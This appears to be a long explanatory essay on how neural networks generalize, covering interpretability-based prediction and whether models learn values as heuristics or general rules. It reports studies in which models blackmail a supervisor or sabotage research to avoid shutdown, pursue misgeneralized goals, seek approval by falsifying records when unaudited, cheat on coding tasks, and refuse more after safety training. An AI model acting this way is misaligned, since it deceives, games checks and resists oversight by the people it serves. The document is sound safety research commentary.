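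Ablation on familiar strings might not reveal the circuit, since removing it could leave every answer unchanged. If the circuit still adds some support for an answer but other parts of the network outweigh it, a researcher could measure that support directly. Saved versions of the network from earlier in training might also show the circuit when it still determined the answers. If the circuit is completely inactive on familiar strings, a researcher would have to find it in the weights or try unusual inputs.

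Ablation results on familiar strings were also an unreliable guide to how the other networks would behave on new ones. Making all attention uniform reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new strings. The sizes of the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for the damage on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others.

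### Calculating the output

The single-stage sorting networks probably use the same mechanism on long lists as on short ones, but it fails on long lists because the numbers are too close together. Researchers can still predict a network's behavior in such a case if they can calculate the error.

An early result of this kind comes from *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which showed that the output of an MLP whose neurons turn negative values into zero quickly becomes a straight line outside the training range. Suppose such a network has learned to square numbers from −10 to 10, and its output continues beyond 10 with a slope of 20, the slope of the square function at 10. For an input of 20 it would give 100 + 20 × 10 = 300 instead of 400, and for 30 it would give 500 instead of 900.

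Part of the reason is simple. As the input grows in one direction, each neuron eventually stays either active or inactive. An active neuron's output then changes at a constant rate, so the sum of all the neurons does too. This doesn't show how soon it happens, which is what Xu and colleagues worked out. If *v* is a direction from zero and *t* is the distance along it, then for large *t*

f((t + h)v) − f(tv) ≈ β × h

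where f is the network's output and β is a constant slope for that direction. The error in the slope shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof assumes a two-layer network that is infinitely wide and changes its weights in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in the output outside the training range.

Extending a straight line is correct if the true function is also linear, but even then the training data must cover every direction. The networks extrapolated badly when one input was constant or always positive in the training data. Xu and colleagues compare this to training on photographs in which camels appear only in deserts, so the network can fit the data without separating the animal from the background.

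Building the nonlinear step into the network's design can also help. Finding a shortest path, for example, involves repeatedly adding distances and keeping the smallest total. A network designed to take the minimum only has to learn the addition, which is linear and so remains correct on longer distances.

These forecasts require knowledge of a network's design and training data, but not of its circuits. They don't carry over directly to language models, which take tokens rather than quantities as input and rescale their internal states at every layer. Forecasts for language models usually have to start from a specific mechanism.

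*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model counts the characters in the current line, compares the count with the length of earlier lines to estimate the remaining space, and checks whether the next word will fit. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The word "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters, including the space, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model starts a new line. Replacing the internal count with the count for a different position changed whether it started a new line.

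The researchers then used their understanding of the attention heads to construct what they call visual illusions, sequences of characters that disrupt the count. They correctly predicted a specific failure, but this was easier than predicting behavior on inputs chosen by somebody else, because they could select inputs for which they had a clear prediction.

A description of how a model counts characters may be accurate only over a limited range. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted a helix to a language model's internal character count. The helix explained 69% of the variation for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300. The model may still count characters in longer lines, but a researcher who relied on shorter lines would use the wrong formula to calculate its output.

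### Checking the mechanism on each new input

Researchers can check on every new input whether the network still uses the familiar mechanism. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used such checks in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers were correct.

In one of their tasks, the prompt gives a city and its country as an example and then asks for the country of another city. The proposed causal model is that the city determines an internal country variable, which determines the answer. The main method, counterfactual simulation, has four steps:

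1. Use distributed alignment search to find the directions in the model's internal state that carry the country, training only on familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Run the model on a new prompt, and save both its answer and the part of its state that lies along those directions.
3. Insert that part into runs on several familiar prompts about other cities.
4. Count how often these runs now produce the saved answer. The more often they do, the more likely the answer is to be correct.

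Suppose the new prompt gives two example cities in Suriname and then asks about Lima. If the model answers Peru and the patched runs also produce Peru, the answer probably came from the usual country variable. If the model copies Suriname from the examples, the country variable may still hold Peru. The patched runs then won't reproduce the model's answer, and the method predicts a mistake. But if the model wrongly represents Lima as a city in Chile, the patched runs will produce Chile too. The method would miss this mistake because the mechanism ran normally on wrong information.

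The other method, value probing, starts from the same directions but doesn't patch anything. It trains a classifier on familiar prompts to read the country from those directions. On a new prompt, the score is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely country. An internal state that falls between two countries gets a low score, so the method predicts a mistake.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence in its answer and with ordinary probes trained to tell correct answers from wrong ones. They used five tasks and changed the prompts for each in two ways. The table gives results for one change per task, using the best version of each method. The score is again the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

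| Task | Change to the prompt | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the name that isn't repeated | Chinese names | over 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Decide whether a price is within a range | Another currency | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Name a city's country | Both examples from Suriname | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | A misleading extra option | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
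| Pretend not to know Harry Potter | Reworded request | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, with an average improvement of 13.84% over the earlier methods. Value probing was usually weaker and sometimes did worse than confidence. Ordinary probes often improved when they used the directions that carried the causal variable. Much of the benefit therefore came from identifying those directions.

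Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence scores also grew as the prompts became harder. With two example cities in Vietnam, the model got 89% of the questions right, and counterfactual simulation and the best confidence score both reached 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the confidence score to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

These predictions are about whether an answer is correct, and they require running the model on the new input first. Developers could use them to catch a bad answer before a user receives it, but not to identify in advance which inputs will cause trouble. Someone must also propose the right causal variable. For multiple-choice questions, where researchers know roughly how the model selects an option but much less about how it works out the answer, the advantage over predicting from confidence was small.

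### Prediction tests in 2026

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested 13 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to solve the same problems in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87% with numerals but only 36%, 18% and 7% in the three languages.

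The researchers used a fast approximation to activation patching to select the 1% of MLP neurons that contributed most to problems written in numerals. They then measured how much these neurons contributed to each problem written in words. The model almost always got the answer wrong when the contribution was low, and was more likely to be right when it was high, though it still often failed. This makes sense if these neurons are necessary but other parts of the model can also go wrong, for example by misreading a number.

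The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but in a detailed comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, the model's uncertainty about its next token was at least as informative. In English, the arithmetic neurons explained 11.0% of the variation in correctness, and uncertainty explained 11.9%. In Spanish, the figures were 5.3% and 20.4%. Each measure added information the other lacked. De Varda and colleagues identified which neurons a model used, but not what they computed, whereas Huang and colleagues tested a specific variable. That may be one reason why examining the network's internals gave a clearer advantage in Huang and colleagues' study.

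*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict whether a model that solved a math olympiad problem will also solve most of its altered versions. For example, a program can change the side lengths of a triangle in a geometry problem and calculate the new answer. In preliminary tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, a simple probe predicted the result correctly 58% of the time and a method based on the model's uncertainty 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The sample was small, so the probe may not be better than chance. Entrants may use output probabilities as well as internals, so even a very accurate entry wouldn't necessarily show that understanding the mechanism helps.

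Developers may also want to predict what a model will do after further training. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on examples that seemed harmless but were designed to give it a particular preference. To predict the effect before fine-tuning, they averaged the original model's internal states over the training examples, then added a multiple of this average to that model's state while it answered questions about its favorite animal, leader or place.

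| Preferred answer | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13% | 26% | 30% |
| The UK | 5% | 13% | 11% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9% | 22% | 98% |
| New York City | 76% | 83% | 3% |

The method predicted the correct direction in three of the four cases but greatly underestimated the preference for Reagan. Training on ordinary data also nearly eliminated New York as an answer, so that drop probably came from a general effect of fine-tuning that the method doesn't reproduce. Wang and colleagues also reported the best result from a range of multiples, and a developer making a real forecast couldn't know in advance which multiple would work best.

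### Forecasting a value without a list of rules

Li and colleagues could test their forecasts because they had two exact rules and could generate strings on which the rules disagreed. Huang and colleagues had a causal variable that they could check by patching. Researchers seldom have exact rules or a causal variable they can check for a value such as honesty. They can train a probe on examples of honest and deceptive answers, but that doesn't show which property of the examples the probe responds to.

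*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five deception probes. Three perfectly separated honest from deceptive answers of the kind used in training, but the best probe scored only 0.72 on two new datasets combined. Most of the probes did well on the dataset where, as in training, the instructions determined whether an answer was deceptive. On the other, where deception depended on the answer's content, none scored above 0.71. A similar probe on a much larger model scored 0.96 on that dataset, so this weakness may not apply to every model.

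Developers could still use the design of the parentheses experiment. They might suspect that a model has learned either to avoid all false statements or to avoid only those a user could catch. Both rules predict the same behavior when users can check everything, but different behavior when a false statement would go unnoticed. Testing the model in such cases could rule out one of them, though the model may follow a third rule that nobody thought of, as the first-symbol networks did.

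## Whether values can be heuristics or general rules in the same sense

A model that avoids all false statements seems to have different values from one that avoids only those a user could catch. What we count as a value determines whether this difference is like the difference between two networks that add by different rules.

### Values, reflexes and knowledge

Here, a model's value is the goal or preference that best explains its choices across many situations. This definition doesn't require feelings or conscious intentions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used a similar idea for agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. They call the reward used in training the intended objective, and the reward an agent appears to pursue its behavioral objective.

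To infer a behavioral objective, we give each candidate goal a prior probability and update it on what the agent does:

probability of goal given behavior ∝ probability of behavior given goal × prior probability of goal

Suppose we don't know whether an agent in a video game is trying to collect a coin or to reach the right-hand end of the level. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, both goals lead to the same moves, so watching more levels doesn't change their probabilities. Now suppose we move the coin, and expect a coin-seeking agent to miss it in 5% of levels and an agent that just heads right to miss it in 50%. Each miss multiplies the odds that the agent is just heading right by ten, so two misses multiply them by a hundred.

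Langosco and colleagues also consider that the agent may have no goal and may instead follow a fixed pattern of behavior. They attribute a goal to it only if a goal explains its behavior better than such a pattern does.

A model with a reflex might refuse every request that mentions explosives because training linked that word to refusal. The reflex affects its choices only when the word appears, whereas a model that wanted to prevent injuries would also be careful with a request that avoided the word. Reflexes are close to heuristics, though a strong reflex can determine the response almost by itself.

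Knowing what is right is different from both. A model could explain on an ethics exam why falsifying data is wrong and then falsify data when asked. Similarly, Llama often had the correct total in its internal state when it named the wrong month.

### A request to alter a research record

Suppose a company trains a model to be honest in customer service. The model learns to quote the real refund policy, admit when a product is out of stock and correct customers who have misunderstood a price. A laboratory then uses the model as an assistant, and a scientist asks it to delete three failed runs from an experiment's record so that the result looks cleaner.

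If the model learned only reflexes about refunds, stock and prices, none of them applies. Its response then depends on its other tendencies, such as following instructions, so it will probably delete the runs. A differently worded request might still trigger a reflex if it resembled a conversation about hiding a defect from a customer.

A model with a general honesty rule would refuse however the scientist phrased the request, because readers of the record would come to believe something false. But the model might have learned to do whatever the people judging it will approve of. Both rules led to the same behavior in customer service, where those people approved of honesty, but in the laboratory a model that seeks approval would act differently depending on who is judging it.

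| Request | Customer service reflexes | General honesty rule | General approval-seeking rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the failed runs; only the scientist will know | Probably deletes them | Refuses | Deletes them |
| The same, worded like a request to hide a product defect | May refuse | Refuses | Deletes them |
| Delete the failed runs; an auditor reviews every change | Probably deletes them | Refuses | Refuses |
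| Correct a mistyped temperature and note the change | Probably does it | Does it | Does it |

Testers could distinguish these possibilities by varying the wording and the audience separately. Real models may combine all three, which would make the results harder to interpret.

### Several ways to extend a value

The sum of 340 and 512 is 852 whatever examples a network learned from. But honest people disagree about whether they should mention failed laboratory runs to a colleague who hasn't asked, and whether they may leave out an outlier when the conventions of the field allow it. Conversations about refunds don't settle these questions for a model that learned honesty from them.

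One of Langosco and colleagues' experiments shows the same problem in a much simpler setting. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted lines or yellow things. Both goals fit the training data, and no further facts about mazes could show which one the designers meant.

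Forecasting a value therefore means asking both how the model will extend it to new situations and which extensions people would accept. The second question often has a clear answer even when people disagree about details. For example, almost nobody would accept a model that is honest only while an auditor is watching.

### Mistakes in ability and mistakes in aim

Another difference is that many mistakes in ability become apparent from their results. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a hypothetical model that has learned to calculate logarithms but also has a heuristic that the answers start with 2. If the model uses a wrong logarithm to simulate a suspension bridge, the simulation will give bad results. A capable model can then trace the error and ignore the heuristic next time, and it has a reason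 to do so whatever its goal is.

Suppose that training meant to make the model nice also rewarded flattery, and the model came to want people to depend on it. If the model notices this desire, it will judge it by the desires it already has, and no failed simulation will show that the desire is wrong. The essay compares this to human evolution. Students try to stay calm in exams because the adrenaline that helped their ancestors escape from tigers now makes them do worse. But people who use contraception aren't usually troubled that they are having fewer descendants, even though evolution selected for having more.

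A model might also want to have the values its developers intended, in which case it would treat the flattery as an error. According to the essay, though, developers would first have to instill that desire and make it strong enough to prevail over the others. A comment on *Advanced Intro to AI Alignment 2 What Values May an AI Learn* (2026) describes the difference in terms of training. The part of an agent that models its environment has to match the environment, but the part that predicts reward only has to match the reward signal, including its mistakes.

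The contrast seems right, though it is less sharp than in the logarithm example. Many mistakes in ability also persist, because a model that gives a wrong sum may never receive a correction. Some apparent failures of value are actually failures of ability. An honest model may delete failed runs without recognizing that this would mislead people, and it can change its behavior once someone points this out. The same correction would only teach an approval-seeking model which changes people object to.

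### A general rule with the wrong aim

In the game CoinRun, an agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

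An average score can hide this. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50% because the coin was often on its path. Even the small difference may have come from the first agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

In another game, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. They had learned to pursue keys as a goal rather than only as a means of opening chests.

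Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. But variety helps only if it separates the intended goal from the alternatives. The original training levels varied widely in layout and obstacles, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

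These were small networks playing simple games. The agents' behavior showed a consistent goal, but the experiments don't show that a single rule inside the network produced it. A separate heuristic for each kind of obstacle could also keep an agent moving right. In CoinRun, the part of the network that chose actions and the part that predicted rewards learned different substitutes for the coin. Still, "it heads right" predicted where the agent would go much better than "it wants the coin".

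### How training might shape values

In an interview, Filan (2023) asked Quintin Pope whether superhuman AI would coherently pursue one goal or have a mishmash of desires that depend on the context. Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory supports the second answer. CHAI, the research center where Turner worked, summarizes the theory in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) with the example of a person whose friend smiles at them. The smile is rewarding, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. Repeated experiences like this create a shard, an influence on decisions that activates in similar situations. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* applies the same idea to artificial networks.

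Shards resemble heuristics because each responds to certain contexts and different shards can support conflicting actions. But unlike a reflex, a shard can also influence plans. An honesty shard might lead the laboratory assistant to look for a way to report the failed runs. Whether the assistant deletes the runs would depend on how strongly the situation activates that shard compared with, for instance, a shard for pleasing the user. The theory is compatible with either outcome, so researchers can use it to predict what the assistant will do only if they already know which shards the model has and what activates them.

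Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* similarly describes a coding AI with a scattered collection of goals loosely centered on completing tasks. Developers then add alignment training, which may not affect all of these goals.

The opposing view is that training favors coherent goals. Companies train models to complete long projects, in which steps must build on each other. A model with conflicting desires would undo its own progress and score lower, so training should weaken those desires or bring them into line. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, adds that once a system's capabilities extend far beyond its training environments, its alignment predictably won't.

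One reply is that more capable agents are often not more unified. A commenter in a debate about this question agreed that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is far more capable. Another pointed out that a sufficiently intelligent agent can tolerate some internal conflict. The argument for coherence therefore supports consistent behavior within one project more strongly than consistent goals from one project to the next. A model needs consistent effort to finish a customer's order or an experiment, but it doesn't need the same final goal for both.

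A third view is that human values are easy to learn because people write about right and wrong all the time, while examples of how to carry out a difficult plan over many months are much scarcer. Even a model that learned only heuristics might then acquire good values before dangerous abilities. Pope and Nora Belrose defended a version of this view in "AI is easy to control". According to *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, a critical response, they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

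In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, Soares objected that nobody doubts an AI will understand what people want, and that the hard part is making it care. Pope replied that Soares had misread the argument, which was that human values are easy for a model to internalize and connect to its decisions, not only easy to know. Pope also rejected arguments from human evolution, saying that evolution and neural network training differ in ways that explain their different results.

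Pope's answer makes the claim relevant to behavior, but the abundance of data doesn't show that it's true. A model that seeks approval also has to learn a lot about human values, since it has to predict what people will approve of. The same data therefore make both honesty and approval seeking easier to learn, and what training rewards partly determines which rule a model learns. If raters prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, approval seeking will score higher than honesty. If they reward only accurate answers, the two rules may score equally well, and pessimists would need a further argument that training favors approval seeking.

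### Do models fail at random or consistently?

A model that pursues the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time it faces the same task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' errors are. They usually collected at least 30 attempts per task and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average result is from the intended one, and variance measures how much the individual results differ from their average. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

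error incoherence = total variance / total error

In coding tasks, for example, each automatic test of the model's code counts as 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. If the code passes with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Three invented models show what the measure captures:

| Model | Passes test 1 | Passes test 2 | Total error | Total variance | Error incoherence |
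|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| C | 90% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

Model C fails least often but has the highest incoherence, because the measure describes the kind of error rather than how common it is.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, all since superseded, on knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that required longer reasoning. Even on the same question, longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones, although accuracy was similar. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, errors on easy questions were less incoherent in larger models. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy.

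They also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. In larger models, bias fell faster than variance, so these models seemed to learn the right target faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. By contrast, in a test with o4-mini, averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged. If bias and variance contribute equally to the error at first, averaging eight answers lowers the incoherence from 0.5 to 0.11. Averaging is seldom possible for actions in the world, which a model often can't undo.

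The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. The idea goes back to Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who had separate groups of people rank animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence and by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But critics noted that the survey's idea of coherence combined having one clear goal with having parts that don't work against each other. An agent could pursue many complicated goals and still be well organized.

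### Objections to the study

In *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* (2026), the blogger RobertM argued that the study's summary was selective, since coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the experiments. For the Gemma 3 models, for example, incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions. RobertM also objected that a small model may be consistently wrong because it lacks ability, which is little evidence of whether a powerful model would have bad aims.

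Hägele and colleagues accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and revised their blog post, but defended the paper. They said the effect of size was complex, but the effect of task length was very robust. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a different explanation for even that effect, which is that some questions may have more answers that seem plausible after long reasoning than after short reasoning, whichever model does the reasoning. The correlation could still help predict errors on similar questions, but it wouldn't show that long reasoning makes a model lose track of its goal.

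The study's definition of bias requires a known correct result, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training goals for their tasks were sound. They expect bias to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. An approval-seeking model whose training rewarded approval would be an example. A model that deliberately hid a bad goal should also make consistent errors when it acted on that goal, but RobertM pointed out that it might appear friendly during the measurements.

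The study also can't distinguish a gap in a set of heuristics from a wrong general rule. It repeated the same task, sometimes with different worked examples in the prompt, and heuristics can fail consistently on the same task. Model A might have a heuristic for the first test and none for the second. Llama's scattered addition errors would also count as bias if it gave the same wrong answer to a sum every time. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers have to compare failures across different situations.

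### Patchy failures and consistent failures

Suppose two laboratory assistants each falsify a record in 300 of 10,000 test requests, a failure rate of 3%. The first relies on incomplete heuristics, and its failures are scattered across topics and wordings. The second seeks approval, and it fails on exactly the 300 requests that nobody was going to check.

A laboratory then uses both assistants for work in which half of the requests go unchecked. If the topics and wordings stay similar, the first assistant will still fail about 3% of the time, but the second will fail 50% of the time. Each of the second assistant's failures may also do more damage, because it can use all its abilities to make the false record convincing. Learning that the second assistant follows a general rule would be reassuring only if the rule were honesty.

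However, the second assistant's failures are easier to predict once testers suspect the rule. They can present the same request with and without an auditor and compare the results. The first assistant's failures have no single cause, so testers would have to search many topics and wordings, and fixing one failure might not fix the others.

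## Safety training that stays narrow and safety training that carries over

If an AI laboratory assistant falsifies records, developers can train it on examples of refusing, but this may improve its behavior only on similar requests. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI compared several kinds of safety training to see which ones improve behavior in situations the training data doesn't cover.

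### Training on cases like the test

Many of these experiments used agentic misalignment evaluations, fictional scenarios in which a model acting as an agent can do harm to protect its goal or avoid replacement. In the best-known one, the model reads a company's email and learns that the employee about to shut it down is having an affair. It can then blackmail the employee.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to remove such behavior from Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. The model misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). The researchers had Claude write many similar scenarios and respond to them, then kept about 10,000 responses that avoided the harmful action. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15%, even though every example showed the right behavior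 in a very similar situation.

To produce new responses, they then gave Claude extra instructions before it answered, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, and removed these instructions from the training data. The new responses also avoided the harmful action, but they more often explained why it would be wrong, where the earlier ones might have ignored the opportunity. Training on the best version reduced misconduct to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

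This suggests that reasons help, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because the extra instructions also made the responses more open about uncertainty and more deferential to humans. A stricter test would remove only the reasons from the better responses.

### Advice that changes actions

The most efficient training data put the user rather than the model in the dilemma. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be able to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval, because attackers exploit the time it takes to get approval. Claude declines to pick a new limit, explains who should decide, and suggests ways to speed up the approval.

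Kutasov and colleagues needed only 3 million tokens of advice conversations to reduce misconduct to about 1%, compared with 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test. In those conversations, the model never had to act for itself or accept its own replacement.

The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a broader automated audit of misaligned behavior, where training on scenarios like the test had made little difference. Anthropic had used such scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model with broader safety training.

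Training on advice had little effect when Claude hadn't rewritten its answers. To produce the data, Claude drafted a response, compared it with the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), and rewrote it. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, misconduct after training was 19%, barely below the original 22%. When they instead skipped an earlier step that improved the users' questions, misconduct was 2%, slightly higher than with the full process. The topic and format of the conversations therefore can't explain the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues think the rewritten answers teach ethical reasoning, but they didn't determine which changes in the text mattered.

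### Falling back on pretraining

Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this training didn't cover situations where the model acts as an agent, so the model fell back on expectations from pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. It treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued as an AI in such a story might.

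Researchers changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude. Its good behavior was apparently tied in part to the character it had played in safety training. But it also misbehaved fairly often as Claude, so the name explains only some of the failures.

If expectations about AI characters affect a model's behavior, changing those expectations should improve it. The researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on invented stories about AIs that behave well, none of them written to resemble the tests. In one experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Even after this training, models answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think, and so did Claude Opus 4.5. A model can therefore learn what Claude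 is supposed to value without fully applying that description to itself.

Misconduct continued to fall during further reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training strengthens those that score well. This happened even in a model that had been given none of the documents. If some other part of training had rewarded the bad behavior, which was the alternative explanation, further reinforcement learning might have made it worse. The result makes that explanation less likely, although the researchers used only training tasks about avoiding harm.

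OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports less success with a similar idea. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, and another on documents about AIs that choose the wrong one. Both models then learned to reason through math and coding problems, without any safety training. The first model gave better answers to multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the documents. The two models did about equally well in most tests with realistic chats, and on average they did not differ significantly when they acted as agents.

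The two results don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic's documents discussed a whole constitution, and many of its stories described a character's thoughts at length, whereas OpenAI's documents came from a single set of scenarios about AI safety. Anthropic also showed that the effect survived later training aimed at harmlessness, while OpenAI tested whether it survived later training aimed at ability, and both findings matter to developers of reasoning models.

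### The same cheeses, different values

When training examples fit more than one value, the documents a model is trained on beforehand can influence which one it learns. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed this with copies of Llama-3.1-8B trained on conversations in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, for American things, or no wider value at all.

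One copy of the model was first trained on documents that attributed the cheese preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. Both were then trained on the same cheese conversations. Afterward, the first copy also preferred more affordable art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

The documents stated these values, so the models could have learned them from the documents alone. To check, the researchers trained other copies on the documents and on general instructions, but not on the cheese conversations. These copies showed the values less consistently, which means the cheese conversations strengthened the values without mentioning them.

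Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment. They wrote a specification, which is a document that describes how a model should behave. It explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends don't justify harmful means. They trained two Qwen models on documents about the specification, and then on short conversations that followed it. For comparison, they trained other copies only on such conversations, with the assistant's written reasoning included.

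| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either kind of training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents first, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The training conversations were short and involved no tools, while the tests required the model to work through a company's email and discover that it might be replaced. The tests differed greatly from the training in format but less in subject, because the specification directly addressed self-preservation, the motive that the tests are designed to provoke. The result doesn't show that the same documents would prevent other behaviors, such as flattery.

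The advantage also shrank as the number of training conversations increased from 1,250 to as many as 80,000. Qwen3-32B eventually did about as well without the documents, provided the conversations included written reasoning. Misconduct was then close to zero with either method, so the test could no longer show whether one generalized better. This comparison used only one training run per condition.

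### Rules and explained rules

Li and colleagues wrote three versions of a specification with the same five core rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third added detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. They used the same amount of training data for each version.

Both longer versions reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules. The explanations were better than the subrules at preventing a model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, such reinterpretation happened 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

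The experiment doesn't show whether the models learned a general rule or a bag of heuristics. We might expect explanations to help a model with a general rule and more subrules to help a model with a bag of heuristics, but both additions helped. An explanation may help a model work out what a rule requires in a new case, or it may just give the model more patterns to respond to. For example, the model may learn to reject any argument that begins with the importance of its own goal.

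### From health advice to computer code

OpenAI tested a different approach, rewarding good behavior during reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, wrote realistic conversations that called for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. The conversations covered 12 domains, including health, law, education and engineering. In one, a user wants to publish a health claim but can't find the study that the assistant cited for it earlier. The assistant should retract the claim.

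These conversations made up 5% of one model's training data in this stage. A comparison model was trained with the same amount of computation but only on the standard data. The first model did better on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks and scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

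In a more demanding experiment, the researchers rewarded good behavior only in health conversations. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 benchmarks unrelated to health, and the average gain over all 19 was 11.3 points. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a large improvement, but a model that reliably followed a rule against cheating would score close to 1.

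The rewards mattered more than the conversations. Seven of the ten benchmarks that Jagadeesh and colleagues checked improved significantly when they rewarded the traits, but none did when they used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead. As in Anthropic's result with unrewritten advice, exposure to difficult situations did little unless the training also favored particularly good responses to them.

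A model can also score better on safety tests by refusing more often. Refusals increased from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment benchmarks and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. But on questions that neither model refused, the model trained on the traits still did better on 19 of 20 benchmarks, so refusals don't account for most of the improvement.

### Why Anthropic's interpretability team is less optimistic

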